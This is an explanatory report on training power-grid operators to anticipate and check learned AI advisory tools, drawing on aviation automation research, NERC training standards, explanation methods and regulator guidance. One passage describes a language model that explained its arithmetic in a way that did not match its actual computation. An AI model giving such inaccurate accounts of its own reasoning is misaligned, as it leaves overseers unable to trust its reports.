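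The main forecast in each tool averages the results of seven models, which can hide disagreement among them. A predicted load of 500 megawatts may come from seven results close to 500 or from results ranging from 200 to 800. An operator who could see the range would know when to be more careful. Even close agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy, since models fitted to similar data can have the same errors. A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather, but operators have had little chance to learn how far to trust either forecast in those conditions.

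Forecasts are the easiest learned tools to get to know, because within hours an operator can compare each prediction with what happened, whether or not anyone acted on the prediction. After a few months, the operator may have learned something useful about a forecast's behaviour, such as that it runs high on cold mornings, without anyone having to extract this from the model.

ERCOT has only proposals for tools that recommend actions. It suggests that large language models could go through live measurements, identify problems and recommend emergency steps such as cutting power to some customers. In the same document, it warns that these models are not adapted to physical principles and that they are less reliable in critical uses because they are probabilistic. It also says that adoption of AI has been slow partly because the models are hard to interpret and explain.

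Elsewhere, automated advice to operators was also mostly at the research stage. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, describes automated decision support as a subject of "research scoping work". It lists topology optimisation, which means choosing which breakers to open or close, as a possible research area. The hypothetical advisory does this task. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has a research system, HADREC, that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) for emergency control.

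Some newer tools help operators find information. One is aLLarMa, which the Electric Power Research Institute has opened for testing (EPRI, 2026). Operators can ask it about alarms in plain English, and it summarizes them and helps rank them by urgency. It would leave the choice of action to the operator, but the ranking still affects what the operator looks at first. If the tool ranked an important alarm too low, the operator might have no reason to ask about it, much as FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had no reason to suspect their silent alarm program.

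Other projects are at an earlier stage. PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for events such as hurricanes and wildfires in PNNL's own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools combine learned models with explicit knowledge of how electricity behaves, partly to reduce language models' errors. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that several of the 278 research projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 concern grid operations. These awards do not show that any control room has adopted the results.

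Security rules also slow adoption. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from NLR, the national laboratory formerly called NREL, states that NERC's rules on protecting critical infrastructure currently allow no cloud service. ERCOT says more cautiously that NERC may need to revise its definitions before control-room systems can use the cloud. For now, NLR wants its language model to run on a company's own premises, even on a laptop. This might make training easier, because a utility with its own copy can choose when to install an update and retrain its operators first.

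Utilities also lack an agreed way to decide when a tool is ready. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project whose founding members include NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO. The planned outputs are a catalogue of risks and failure modes, templates for vendors and utilities to document a particular system's risks, and an open-source toolkit for assessing the system. EPRI intends these for deployment decisions, but an instructor would also need a vendor's list of the conditions in which its tool fails. Researchers have tried behaviour descriptions of this kind with other users.

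### What the training standard requires

PER-005-2, the current version of PER-005, took effect in the United States on 1 July 2016, according to NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026). Some Canadian provinces adopt the standard separately. British Columbia phased it in during 2016 and 2017, and AESO's *Operations Personnel Training* gives July 2029 as the date for Alberta's version.

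NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* leaves the content of the training to each company. The company must use a documented method to list the real-time tasks on which reliability depends, and base its training on that list. Every year it must review the list, evaluate the training, and make any changes the evaluation shows to be necessary. NERC calls this a systematic approach, which in practice means working out what skills and knowledge each task needs, teaching them, and checking that people can do the task and that the course works.

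The company must verify at least once that each operator can perform every task assigned to them. If it adds or changes a task, it must verify within six months that operators can perform it. Companies responsible for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits must also give emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. Exceeding one of these limits could start failures that spread across a wide area.

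Nothing in these requirements is specific to learned tools. A company could use them to train operators on an advisory, but much would depend on how it worded the task list. If the list includes "relieve an overloaded line", the company might decide that the advisory leaves the task unchanged, because the operator still has to relieve the overload. If it decides that the task has changed, it has six months to verify that its operators have kept up. A vendor that retrained the tool every three months could change it twice in that time.

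NERC's guidance calls for a standard of performance for a task that an examiner can measure or observe, such as returning the loading to within normal limits. That works well for a task done by hand, but an operator using an advisory tool that is usually right could meet the same standard by accepting every recommendation. The examiner would learn that the operator and the tool together could relieve the overload, but not whether the operator could have anticipated the recommendation or recognised a bad one. To test that, the company would need to add a task such as "identify and reject an unsafe recommendation" and include some unsafe recommendations in the exercise.

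A single verification would also fail to detect any later loss of knowledge. Javaux's theory predicts that pilots lose the rules they rarely use, and operators could lose rarely used facts about an advisory in the same way. PER-005-2 requires a yearly evaluation of the training programme, which might reveal this loss, but it does not require the company to verify each operator again on an unchanged task.

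The simulation requirement has a similar gap. NERC asks for technology that "replicates the operational behavior" of the bulk electric system (the high-voltage network and its generators), which a simulator could do without including the advisory software. Operators would then practise emergencies on a realistic grid without the software that might surprise them. A useful exercise would run the same version of that software as the control room, since an older version might make different recommendations in the same emergency.

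NERC seems unlikely to revise PER-005-2 soon. Its draft plan of August 2026 postpones the ten-year review of seven standards, including this one, until NERC has changed how it develops standards. NERC expects the new process to be fully in place in the second half of 2027. It reports no compliance concerns, event analysis findings or industry feedback suggesting deficiencies in the seven. That is reasonable evidence that the standard works for present tools, but few learned advisories are in use, so operators have had little opportunity to find problems with training for them. The plan names AI tools, cloud technologies and large computing loads as the main subjects of the next three years' work, so NERC may address AI elsewhere before it returns to operator training.

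### NERC's white paper on AI

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC argued that training must give operators the mental models they need to work with AI tools. Aviation used the same remedy, but NERC did not describe how an instructor would build a mental model of a tool that nobody can explain.

NERC also advised companies to teach operators that an AI tool may reach its answer in an unexpected way. This training could keep an operator from dismissing a sound proposal to open a distant breaker. But it could also teach operators to ignore strangeness, which is one of the few cues that something has gone wrong.

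How useful that cue is depends on how often good and bad recommendations look strange. Suppose that an advisory makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are bad. Half of the bad ones look strange to an experienced operator, and so do a tenth of the good ones. The operator then sees 25 bad recommendations and 95 good ones that look strange, so the chance that a strange one is bad is

25 / (25 + 95) ≈ 0.21.

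About four-fifths of the strange recommendations are sound, as NERC's advice would lead an operator to expect. But a strange recommendation is about seven times as likely to be bad as an ordinary-looking one, since only 25 of the 880 ordinary-looking ones are bad. The operator should check the strange ones more carefully and be ready to accept most of them. These numbers are invented, and a utility would have to estimate its own by running the advisory on simulated cases and asking operators which recommendations looked odd. It would also need another way to catch the 25 bad recommendations that look ordinary, because an operator who relied on strangeness alone would accept them.

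The white paper also argues for high-fidelity simulators. These would let operators see how the tool responds to emergencies that rarely happen on the real grid, and what would have happened if they had rejected its advice. The instructor would still have to choose scenarios in which the tool fails, because random practice could easily miss them.

NERC's evidence from the industry includes a survey with 47 respondents. Even if NERC had picked them at random, a result of 50 per cent would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. People already interested in AI may also have been more willing to reply. Like the pilot surveys, the NERC survey can't show whether people can predict what a tool will do.

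### Checking a program without knowing its insides

Operators already depend on programs that most of them could not explain in detail, such as the state estimator. An operator can learn to judge it without being able to write its equations, by checking whether it converged, how large its residuals are and what alarms it has raised.

The estimator starts with a guess at the voltages across the grid and adjusts it repeatedly. If *zᵢ* is a meter's reading and *hᵢ*(*x*) is what the meter should read when the grid is in condition *x*, the usual method looks for the condition that minimises

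*J*(*x*) = Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*²,

where *σᵢ* is the typical error of that meter, so that accurate meters count for more. The program has converged when another adjustment would hardly change the answer. If the adjustments never settle down, it has no solution to offer and raises an alarm.

A residual is the difference between what a meter reads and what the fitted solution says it should read. Consider a substation with one line coming in and two lines, A and B, going out. Nobody uses power at the substation itself, so the incoming flow must equal the two outgoing flows together, ignoring losses. Line A has a meter at each end. Treating all four meters as equally accurate, and fitting the flows directly to keep the arithmetic simple, gives this result:

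| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 | 102 | −2 |
| Line A, near end | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| Line A, far end | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| Line B | 50 | 48 | +2 |

The near-end meter on line A has the largest residual. If the program discards that reading, the other three agree, with 100 megawatts coming in and 50 leaving on each line. In practice, the program first divides each residual by the amount it would normally vary by chance, and commonly treats a result above about 3 as suspicious. If these meters are typically accurate to one megawatt, the result for the near-end meter is about 7.7.

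The operator can act on a flagged meter or a failure to converge without knowing how the program searched for its solution. Somebody should check the flagged meter, and after a failure to converge, the operator should not rely on the picture of the grid until support staff have found the cause.

These checks can also fail. If the substation had one meter on each outgoing line and none on the incoming one, the fit would match both readings exactly, so both residuals would be zero however wrong the readings were. A false breaker status can spread errors across several healthy meters, so that the largest residual points to the wrong place. Residuals also cannot show that the program has stopped running, as it did in 2003.

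People who know the rules can still miss a bad input. ERCOT's real-time market uses an optimisation program to calculate how much each generator should produce, and ERCOT traced most of its price anomalies to errors in the program's input data. Its rule-based checks were slow, and some errors could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a learned tool to find such errors faster, with encouraging early results. Its introduction to the tool lists anomaly detection among the techniques already deployed, but its fuller description says the tool was still in development.

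A learned advisory has no direct equivalent of the estimator's residual. The estimator checks its solution against redundant measurements using equations that hold in every condition. The advisory's network only turns an input into an output, and it will produce a recommendation even if the input is unlike anything in its training data. A developer could add a warning for unusual inputs or for disagreement between several models, but neither would catch every error. Operators therefore have different chances to notice a mistake with each of the three kinds of program.

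| Program | Possible warning at the time | What the operator can learn later |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator | Failure to converge or a large residual | Whether support staff found a faulty meter or status |
| Learned forecast | Disagreement with another forecast | What the load or generation turned out to be |
| Learned switching advisory | A separate power-flow check shows an overload | What happened if the operator accepted, or a simulated result if the operator refused |

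For the advisory, a separate power-flow check is probably the most useful of these, but it could stop being independent if a learned model performed it too. At the Department of Energy's research summit in July 2026, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory described learned models of the grid that take over work from slower physics-based methods. According to POWER, he said they can speed up studies for connecting data centres by as much as a thousand times. ERCOT has also suggested using machine learning to speed up calculations of the cheapest way to run the grid within its limits. These models could let operators examine far more scenarios. But if an operator used one learned model to check another, and both had been trained on similar simulations, both might be wrong in the same unusual condition. The company would still need a conventional calculation for the action the operator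 was about to take.

ERCOT hopes that post-hoc explanation methods such as LIME will make learned tools understandable, and believes they could change how people explain and trust decisions made with AI. In Hase and Bansal's small experiment, though, LIME and similar methods gave people little reliable help in predicting a model's outputs. A list of influential voltages would also help an operator much less than a large residual, because the list would not indicate whether the recommendation was wrong.

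Companies may also need to train their instructors first. ERCOT says it has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems and that few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine-learning software. An instructor with that background could teach what a switching action does to the grid, but might not know to ask a vendor which conditions were rare in the training data.

### Studies with grid operators

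No published experiment seems to have measured system operators' mental models of a learned assistant, or how often the assistant surprised them. Most work so far shows only what a tool can do.

NREL presents eGridGPT, for example, as a proof of concept for a control-room assistant that automates the study of how an event or action would affect the grid. It would use a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid fed with real-time measurements, to run many studies that staff would otherwise set up by hand. NREL next plans to combine eGridGPT and the digital twin in a fully automated system that gives operators recommendations with measures of risk. The simulations could test the recommended actions, but only an experiment with operators could show whether they can predict the recommendations or would reject a bad one.

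RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has held competitions that rank learned programs by how well they keep a simulated grid running, but no operator has to work with the programs. The European project AI4REALNET is more relevant because it is developing AI to assist people who run power grids, railways and air traffic, but it does not seem to have published measurements of mental models or surprise either. PNNL's planned trials with Amazon aim to reduce the burden on operators, so they also might not measure whether operators can anticipate what the tool will do.

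Companies that must provide simulator training already have most of the equipment for such an experiment and could add an advisory to some sessions. Recruiting enough people would be harder. Suppose a company has 40 operators and randomly assigns half to a new course on where the advisory fails. If 50 per cent of the untrained group reject a bad recommendation, nearly 90 per cent of the trained group would have to reject it for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. A smaller but worthwhile benefit would probably go undetected, as may have happened in the MD-11 experiment, which had nine pilots in each group. Testing each operator on several recommendations would make smaller benefits easier to detect, as would pooling results from several companies that use the same advisory.

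## Arguments over whether the training carries over

No experiment with system operators has settled whether the training that helped pilots would also work for a learned tool, so the disagreement is over which part of the training mattered. If pilots mainly needed to know what each mode senses, controls and aims for, a vendor could write much the same lesson about a learned tool's advisories. It is less clear how to adapt the training if it worked because instructors could check the lessons against the automation's written rules, since a learned tool has no such rules. Some researchers hope to recover equivalent logic from the network after it is trained, and others would rather not use a network for such decisions at all.

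### How little engineering pilots needed

Robert Mauro and his colleagues at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, make the best case for carrying the training over. Their list of what a pilot must know about a mode includes no code or control theory. Mauro adds in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that the work has implications wherever people use intelligent or "quasi-intelligent" computer systems.

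A vendor could fill in most of that list for the hypothetical overload advisory by stating where the advisory gets its data, what it can propose and what its developers rewarded. An operator who knew this would not expect the advisory to account for anything missing from its inputs.

The FAA takes a similar view in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It wants engineers to treat problems between people and automation as human-factors problems, not AI problems, unless AI brings risks that other automation might not. It says aviation should apply its existing experience of design, evaluation and training.

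The last item on Mauro's list, what the system will do next, is the problem. His survey suggests how hard this becomes to predict when the computation is hidden. Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots short accounts of events in which a properly working autoflight system had surprised its crew, and asked them to explain each one; 178 of the questionnaires were usable. The table shows, for each event, the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

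| Event | What the pilot had to know | Share of pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flew through the radio beam leading to the runway | A turn that is too sharp and too late overshoots, as it would by hand | 83% |
| Aircraft ignored a new altitude while levelling off | The autopilot stops accepting a new altitude once capture begins | 49% |
| Aircraft would not turn just after take-off | The autopilot does not allow the turn below a certain height | 48% |
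| Aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | The change can leave a gap in the flight plan, and the computer then holds the last heading | 29% |
| Aircraft missed altitude restrictions in a programmed descent | The result depends on the aircraft's position, speed and energy, in a calculation the pilot cannot see | 21% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 19 to 86 per cent, but those look like numbers of pilots.)

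Pilots scored well when the same thing would have happened in manual flight, and badly when the answer depended on data and calculations inside the flight management computer. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training was related to the scores. If that pattern holds, an advisory whose whole computation is hidden would be even harder.

The pattern is only suggestive, because Mauro and colleagues had no independent measure of complexity and the five events differ in other ways. The survey is also not evidence against a course built on their list. They did not test such a course, and they took the poor scores as a reason to offer one. The list would give a grid operator a useful outline of the advisory, but nothing in it would have led anyone to expect a breaker 80 kilometres away.

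### Lessons without a rule book

One view is that the training does not carry over, because an instructor could never show that a lesson about a learned tool was true. An instructor who teaches an airliner's vertical navigation can look up its rules, and an analyst with a model checker can even prove that a simplified version of those rules will never mislead a pilot, provided the description of the machine is right. Both need a specification, and a learned tool has none at the level where its behaviour arises.

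Certifiers face the same gap. Engineers normally begin with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and component, and show that each level satisfies the one above. When the component is learned, the FAA writes, "those links are broken". Its example is a neural network whose thousands of weights do basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a requirement. Engineers also list beforehand how each component might fail and what would follow, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned system's anomalous behaviour this way. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also calls existing avionics standards insufficient, because data rather than requirements drive the development of learned systems.

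An instructor faces the same problem, because a rule such as "the advisory tends to recommend redispatch when spare generation is cheap" summarizes past cases and may not hold in the next one.

However, an instructor can test a lesson without a rule book. Suppose the vendor runs the advisory on *n* simulated overloads with cheap spare generation, and it recommends redispatch every time. If exceptions really occurred at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none would be

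(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 3,000 cases, that chance is below 5 per cent for any *p* above about 0.001. The instructor could therefore teach, with 95 per cent confidence, that exceptions occur less than once in a thousand such overloads. This claim is much better than an anecdote, but unlike a model checker's proof, it covers only conditions like the simulated ones.

Both the US working group and Vakil and Hansman found that aviation courses, too, often fell short of their own ideal. The contrast is partly with what aviation instructors could have checked, and less with what they actually checked.

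A tested lesson also depends on the tool not changing. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, whose weights do not change in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. It would put each new version of a learned system through safety assurance again, and an instructor could retest the lessons at the same time. If the advisory kept adapting in the control room, a lesson could become false without anyone releasing an update. Because the specification is missing, nobody can prove a lesson true, but an instructor can still teach regularities that somebody has tested on the installed version.

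### Explanations as a source of the missing logic

Some people in the grid industry expect explanation methods to close the gap. ERCOT's Venkat Tirupati and Weihui Fu gave a talk titled *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (2025), on transparency and trust in grid operations. In the strongest version of their case, an operator who read "switching, because the usual power station has no spare capacity" could understand that recommendation and anticipate the next one without understanding the whole network. Over several months, such messages might give the operator a working mental model.

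That depends on whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous as teaching material because it can still sound sensible to an engineer. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, separate narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that offer testable evidence. The vendor can test the message about spare capacity by giving the station more capacity in a saved case. If the advisory still recommends switching, the message was wrong, or at least incomplete.

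Some popular methods have failed tests of this kind. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, which should have completely changed any faithful explanation. For some methods the highlighted picture hardly changed, so it could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Other methods passed, including one of the simplest, which measures how much the output changes as each pixel changes. Passing shows only that a method is sensitive to the weights, so the test is a minimum standard.

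LIME has a different weakness for this purpose. Its simple formula may be accurate around one case but wrong for slightly different ones. An operator wondering about the evening load is asking about a different case, possibly one past the point where the recommendation changes.

Some researchers take the more ambitious approach of looking for the computation inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers could check their own account by suppressing parts of the network and seeing whether the output changed as predicted, whereas the model's account had no such support.

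That is progress on faithfulness, but it isn't yet enough to build a training course on. The team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing a single short prompt could take a person hours. They also worked with an approximate substitute for the model, which can differ from the original. An instructor might use such methods to investigate one alarming recommendation, but an operator with an overloaded line could not wait for them.

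The experiments with the apartment-price model showed that even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. An explanation method would therefore have to be checked against the neural network for accuracy and tested with operators to see whether it helps them.

### A model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining networks is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that an explanation that matched the network in every case would itself be a readable model, so nobody would need the network. An explanation that matches in, say, 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

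Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than raw pixels or sound. One model she cites uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. The same approach looks promising for grid data, since engineers can interpret voltages, flows and breaker positions.

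Choosing a switching action is a harder problem than answering yes or no, however. Suppose a substation connects six lines and generators, and each can go on either of two busbars, the heavy conductors that join them. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so there are

2⁶ / 2 = 32

distinct arrangements, or 31 alternatives to the present one. A grid with 500 such substations offers 15,500 changes at a single substation, and the best one can depend on flows a long way off. A list of rules short enough to learn might miss many good actions. A list long enough to include them might be no easier to learn than the network's behaviour.

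The closest measurement of the drawbacks of readable logic comes from the simulated grids used in RTE's competitions. In *Managing Power Grids through Topology Actions* (2023), Malte Lehna and colleagues compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based one that tried out candidate actions in simulation. The two performed about equally well, but the rule-based agent was much slower. The comparison doesn't quite test Rudin's proposal, which is to fit a readable model to data, because the rule-based agent searched for actions instead. A real transmission network also has many more actions to try.

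A utility would have to measure the cost on its own grid, and the tool's accuracy would be only part of it. Suppose a network gives 20 bad recommendations in 1,000 and a readable model gives 50. If operators catch 30 per cent of the network's errors and 80 per cent of the readable model's, the numbers that get through are

20 × 0.7 = 14 and 50 × 0.2 = 10.

The less accurate tool then does better. But the catch rates are invented, and what happened with the apartment model is a reason not to assume that readability raises them. A readable model is more certain to help instructors, because it gives them a rule book again. An analyst can search it for traps, and an instructor can look up the answer to a trainee's question. Rudin's argument seems hard to reject where a readable model performs about as well as a network.

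### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both explanations and training in its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have and wants explanations from Level 1B upwards. The advisory would be at Level 1B, since it helps a person choose an action but leaves the decision and the action to that person.

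The explanation should let the user judge whether the proposed action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, the source of its data and any trade-off, such as one between cost and risk. The developer should suit the detail and timing to the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. The developer should also ensure that each explanation is valid. The research on faithfulness shows that this is difficult, and EASA suggests no means of complying with that objective.

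EASA describes training as a form of "latent explainability", in which users who have learned how a system works can explain what it is doing without waiting for an explanation on the screen. Like Mauro's similar position, this assumes that somebody can teach how the system works. More practically, EASA also demands that users learn procedures for warnings that the inputs are outside the range the system was designed for, and for warnings that confidence in its output is low. An instructor could teach these procedures without knowing anything about the weights.

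The 2024 paper deferred reinforcement learning, so it did not cover advisory tools trained by rewarding their actions. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August, adds that technique. A separate proposal from November 2025 would set EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal supports systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

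The FAA's roadmap gives less detail on explanations and lists AI explainability among the subjects that need research. It emphasises that pilots need a "solid understanding of the modes, operation, and malfunction" of automation. It also discourages describing AI as though it were a person, because a pilot might then expect it to malfunction as a person would. Control room operators who think of the advisory as an experienced colleague could make the same mistake.

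Aviation regulators have no authority over grid control rooms, and much of this material is still guidance or proposals. A grid company can use it as a list of things to demand from a vendor.

### A course for the overload advisory

The best way to test whether aviation training carries over is to try to write the course. The table lists the parts of a course on an autoflight system, along with any counterpart each has in the advisory.

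| Part of the course | Counterpart in the advisory | Who could supply it | How an instructor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sensors | Yes, a list of the data it receives | Vendor, and the staff who run the state estimator | Alter one input in a saved case and rerun it |
| Goals | Partly, as the score the developers used in training | Vendor | Compare its choices with those of a conventional optimisation program |
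| Modes | Only in the ordinary software around the network | Vendor | Read the specification and try each setting |
| Transitions | Yes, but without written conditions | Vendor or utility, by experiment | Vary conditions until the recommendation changes |
| Displays | Yes, including warnings about unusual inputs | Vendor, with operators' advice | Feed in unusual cases and count missed and false warnings |
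| Failure diagnosis | For bad inputs, but hardly for errors inside the network | Utility, with the vendor's test results | Plant faults in a simulator and see whether trainees find them |

Training about inputs carries over best. A list of the inputs gives operators some firm knowledge of the advisory's structure, because the advisory cannot respond to something it cannot detect. If no input records the presence of maintenance crews, the operator must always check for them. The list doesn't show how much each input matters in a given case, so the instructor also needs to experiment.

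The advisory's goal is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than an autopilot's goal is. An autopilot holding 5,000 feet continually compares the aircraft's altitude with that target and corrects the difference. The advisory may make no such comparison. Its developers rewarded low-cost relief during training, which produced a network that usually recommends it. In a condition unlike the training cases, the network may recommend something that serves no goal its developers would recognise. An instructor should therefore teach the goal as a tendency, along with how often the advisory misses it.

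A network has no modes in the cockpit sense, but EASA's concept paper notes that a learned model normally comes with conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In the advisory, this software might control when the network runs, what the screen shows if the state estimator fails, and which breakers the network can never propose opening. These are written rules, so the aviation method applies to them in full. Some surprises that operators blame on the network may well come from this software.

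Transitions are the hardest part, and the afternoon surprise shows how an instructor could approach them. To find out why the advisory stopped recommending redispatch, the vendor can change one quantity at a time in the saved case. Suppose the recommendation returns to redispatch once the station that has to increase its output has more than 40 megawatts to spare. That suggests a rule that operators can expect a switching action when the station has less than 40 megawatts to spare.

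The instructor then needs to test the rule on other cases. Suppose it correctly predicts the kind of action in 460 of 500 simulated overloads of the same line, or 92 per cent. An operator could learn the rule in a minute and would no longer find the afternoon's recommendation strange. The 40 exceptions deserve as much attention as the rule, and the vendor should look for what they have in common.

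This method finds useful rules but cannot find all of them. Trying 20 values of one quantity takes 20 runs, but trying every combination of 20 values for ten quantities takes 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, which would last more than 300 years at a thousand runs a second. The state estimator outputs far more than ten quantities, so an instructor can only ever teach from a small part of the advisory's possible behaviour.

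The operator has one advantage over a pilot, because a copy of the advisory tool can run on the forecast conditions for the coming evening and show what it would recommend. If the forecast is good and the tool hasn't changed in the meantime, the operator can answer Wiener's question about what the automation will do next without a mental model of the tool. A display could show this forecast recommendation beside the present one. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest that displays should also distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe behaviour.

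For failure diagnosis, an instructor could copy the Delft experiment and let trainees work out the fault with hints. In one exercise, the state estimator has the wrong status for a breaker, and the advisory recommends something odd. The trainee should suspect the data, find the large residual, correct the status and check whether the recommendation changes. In another exercise, the inputs are correct but the recommendation is still bad, so there is no faulty component to find. The trainee should reject the recommendation, relieve the line by conventional means and report the case to the vendor.

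### What a power-flow study leaves open

The operator can do much of this safely because a power-flow study tests an action independently of the neural network that proposed it. EASA's 2026 conference paper similarly suggests that some AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. However, a single power-flow study falls well short of full verification, even when its data are correct.

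One reason is that the grid has to survive the next failure as well. In the afternoon case, opening the breaker would bring the overloaded line down to 94 per cent of its rating. Suppose the rating is 500 megawatts, so the line would carry 470. A neighbouring line carries 300, and 40 per cent of that would move to the first line if the neighbour tripped. In the usual linear approximation, the new flow would be

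470 + 0.4 × 300 = 590 megawatts,

or 118 per cent of the rating. The recommendation passes the simple check and leaves the grid one failure away from a worse overload than before. To catch this, the operator's software has to repeat the calculation for the loss of every major line and generator.

An ordinary power-flow study describes the grid after it has settled. It does not show the swings in voltage and power in the seconds after a breaker opens, which need a separate dynamic simulation. The study also covers only one set of conditions, so an action that is sound at four o'clock may cause an overload at six.

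Finally, a recommendation can pass the study without being the best action. The operator can run the same study on the expected redispatch. If that fails because the power station has too little spare capacity, the operator has a good reason for switching, but it may not be why the tool recommended it, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next recommendation. If both actions pass, the operator can choose between them on cost and risk, but still won't know why the tool made the unexpected recommendation.
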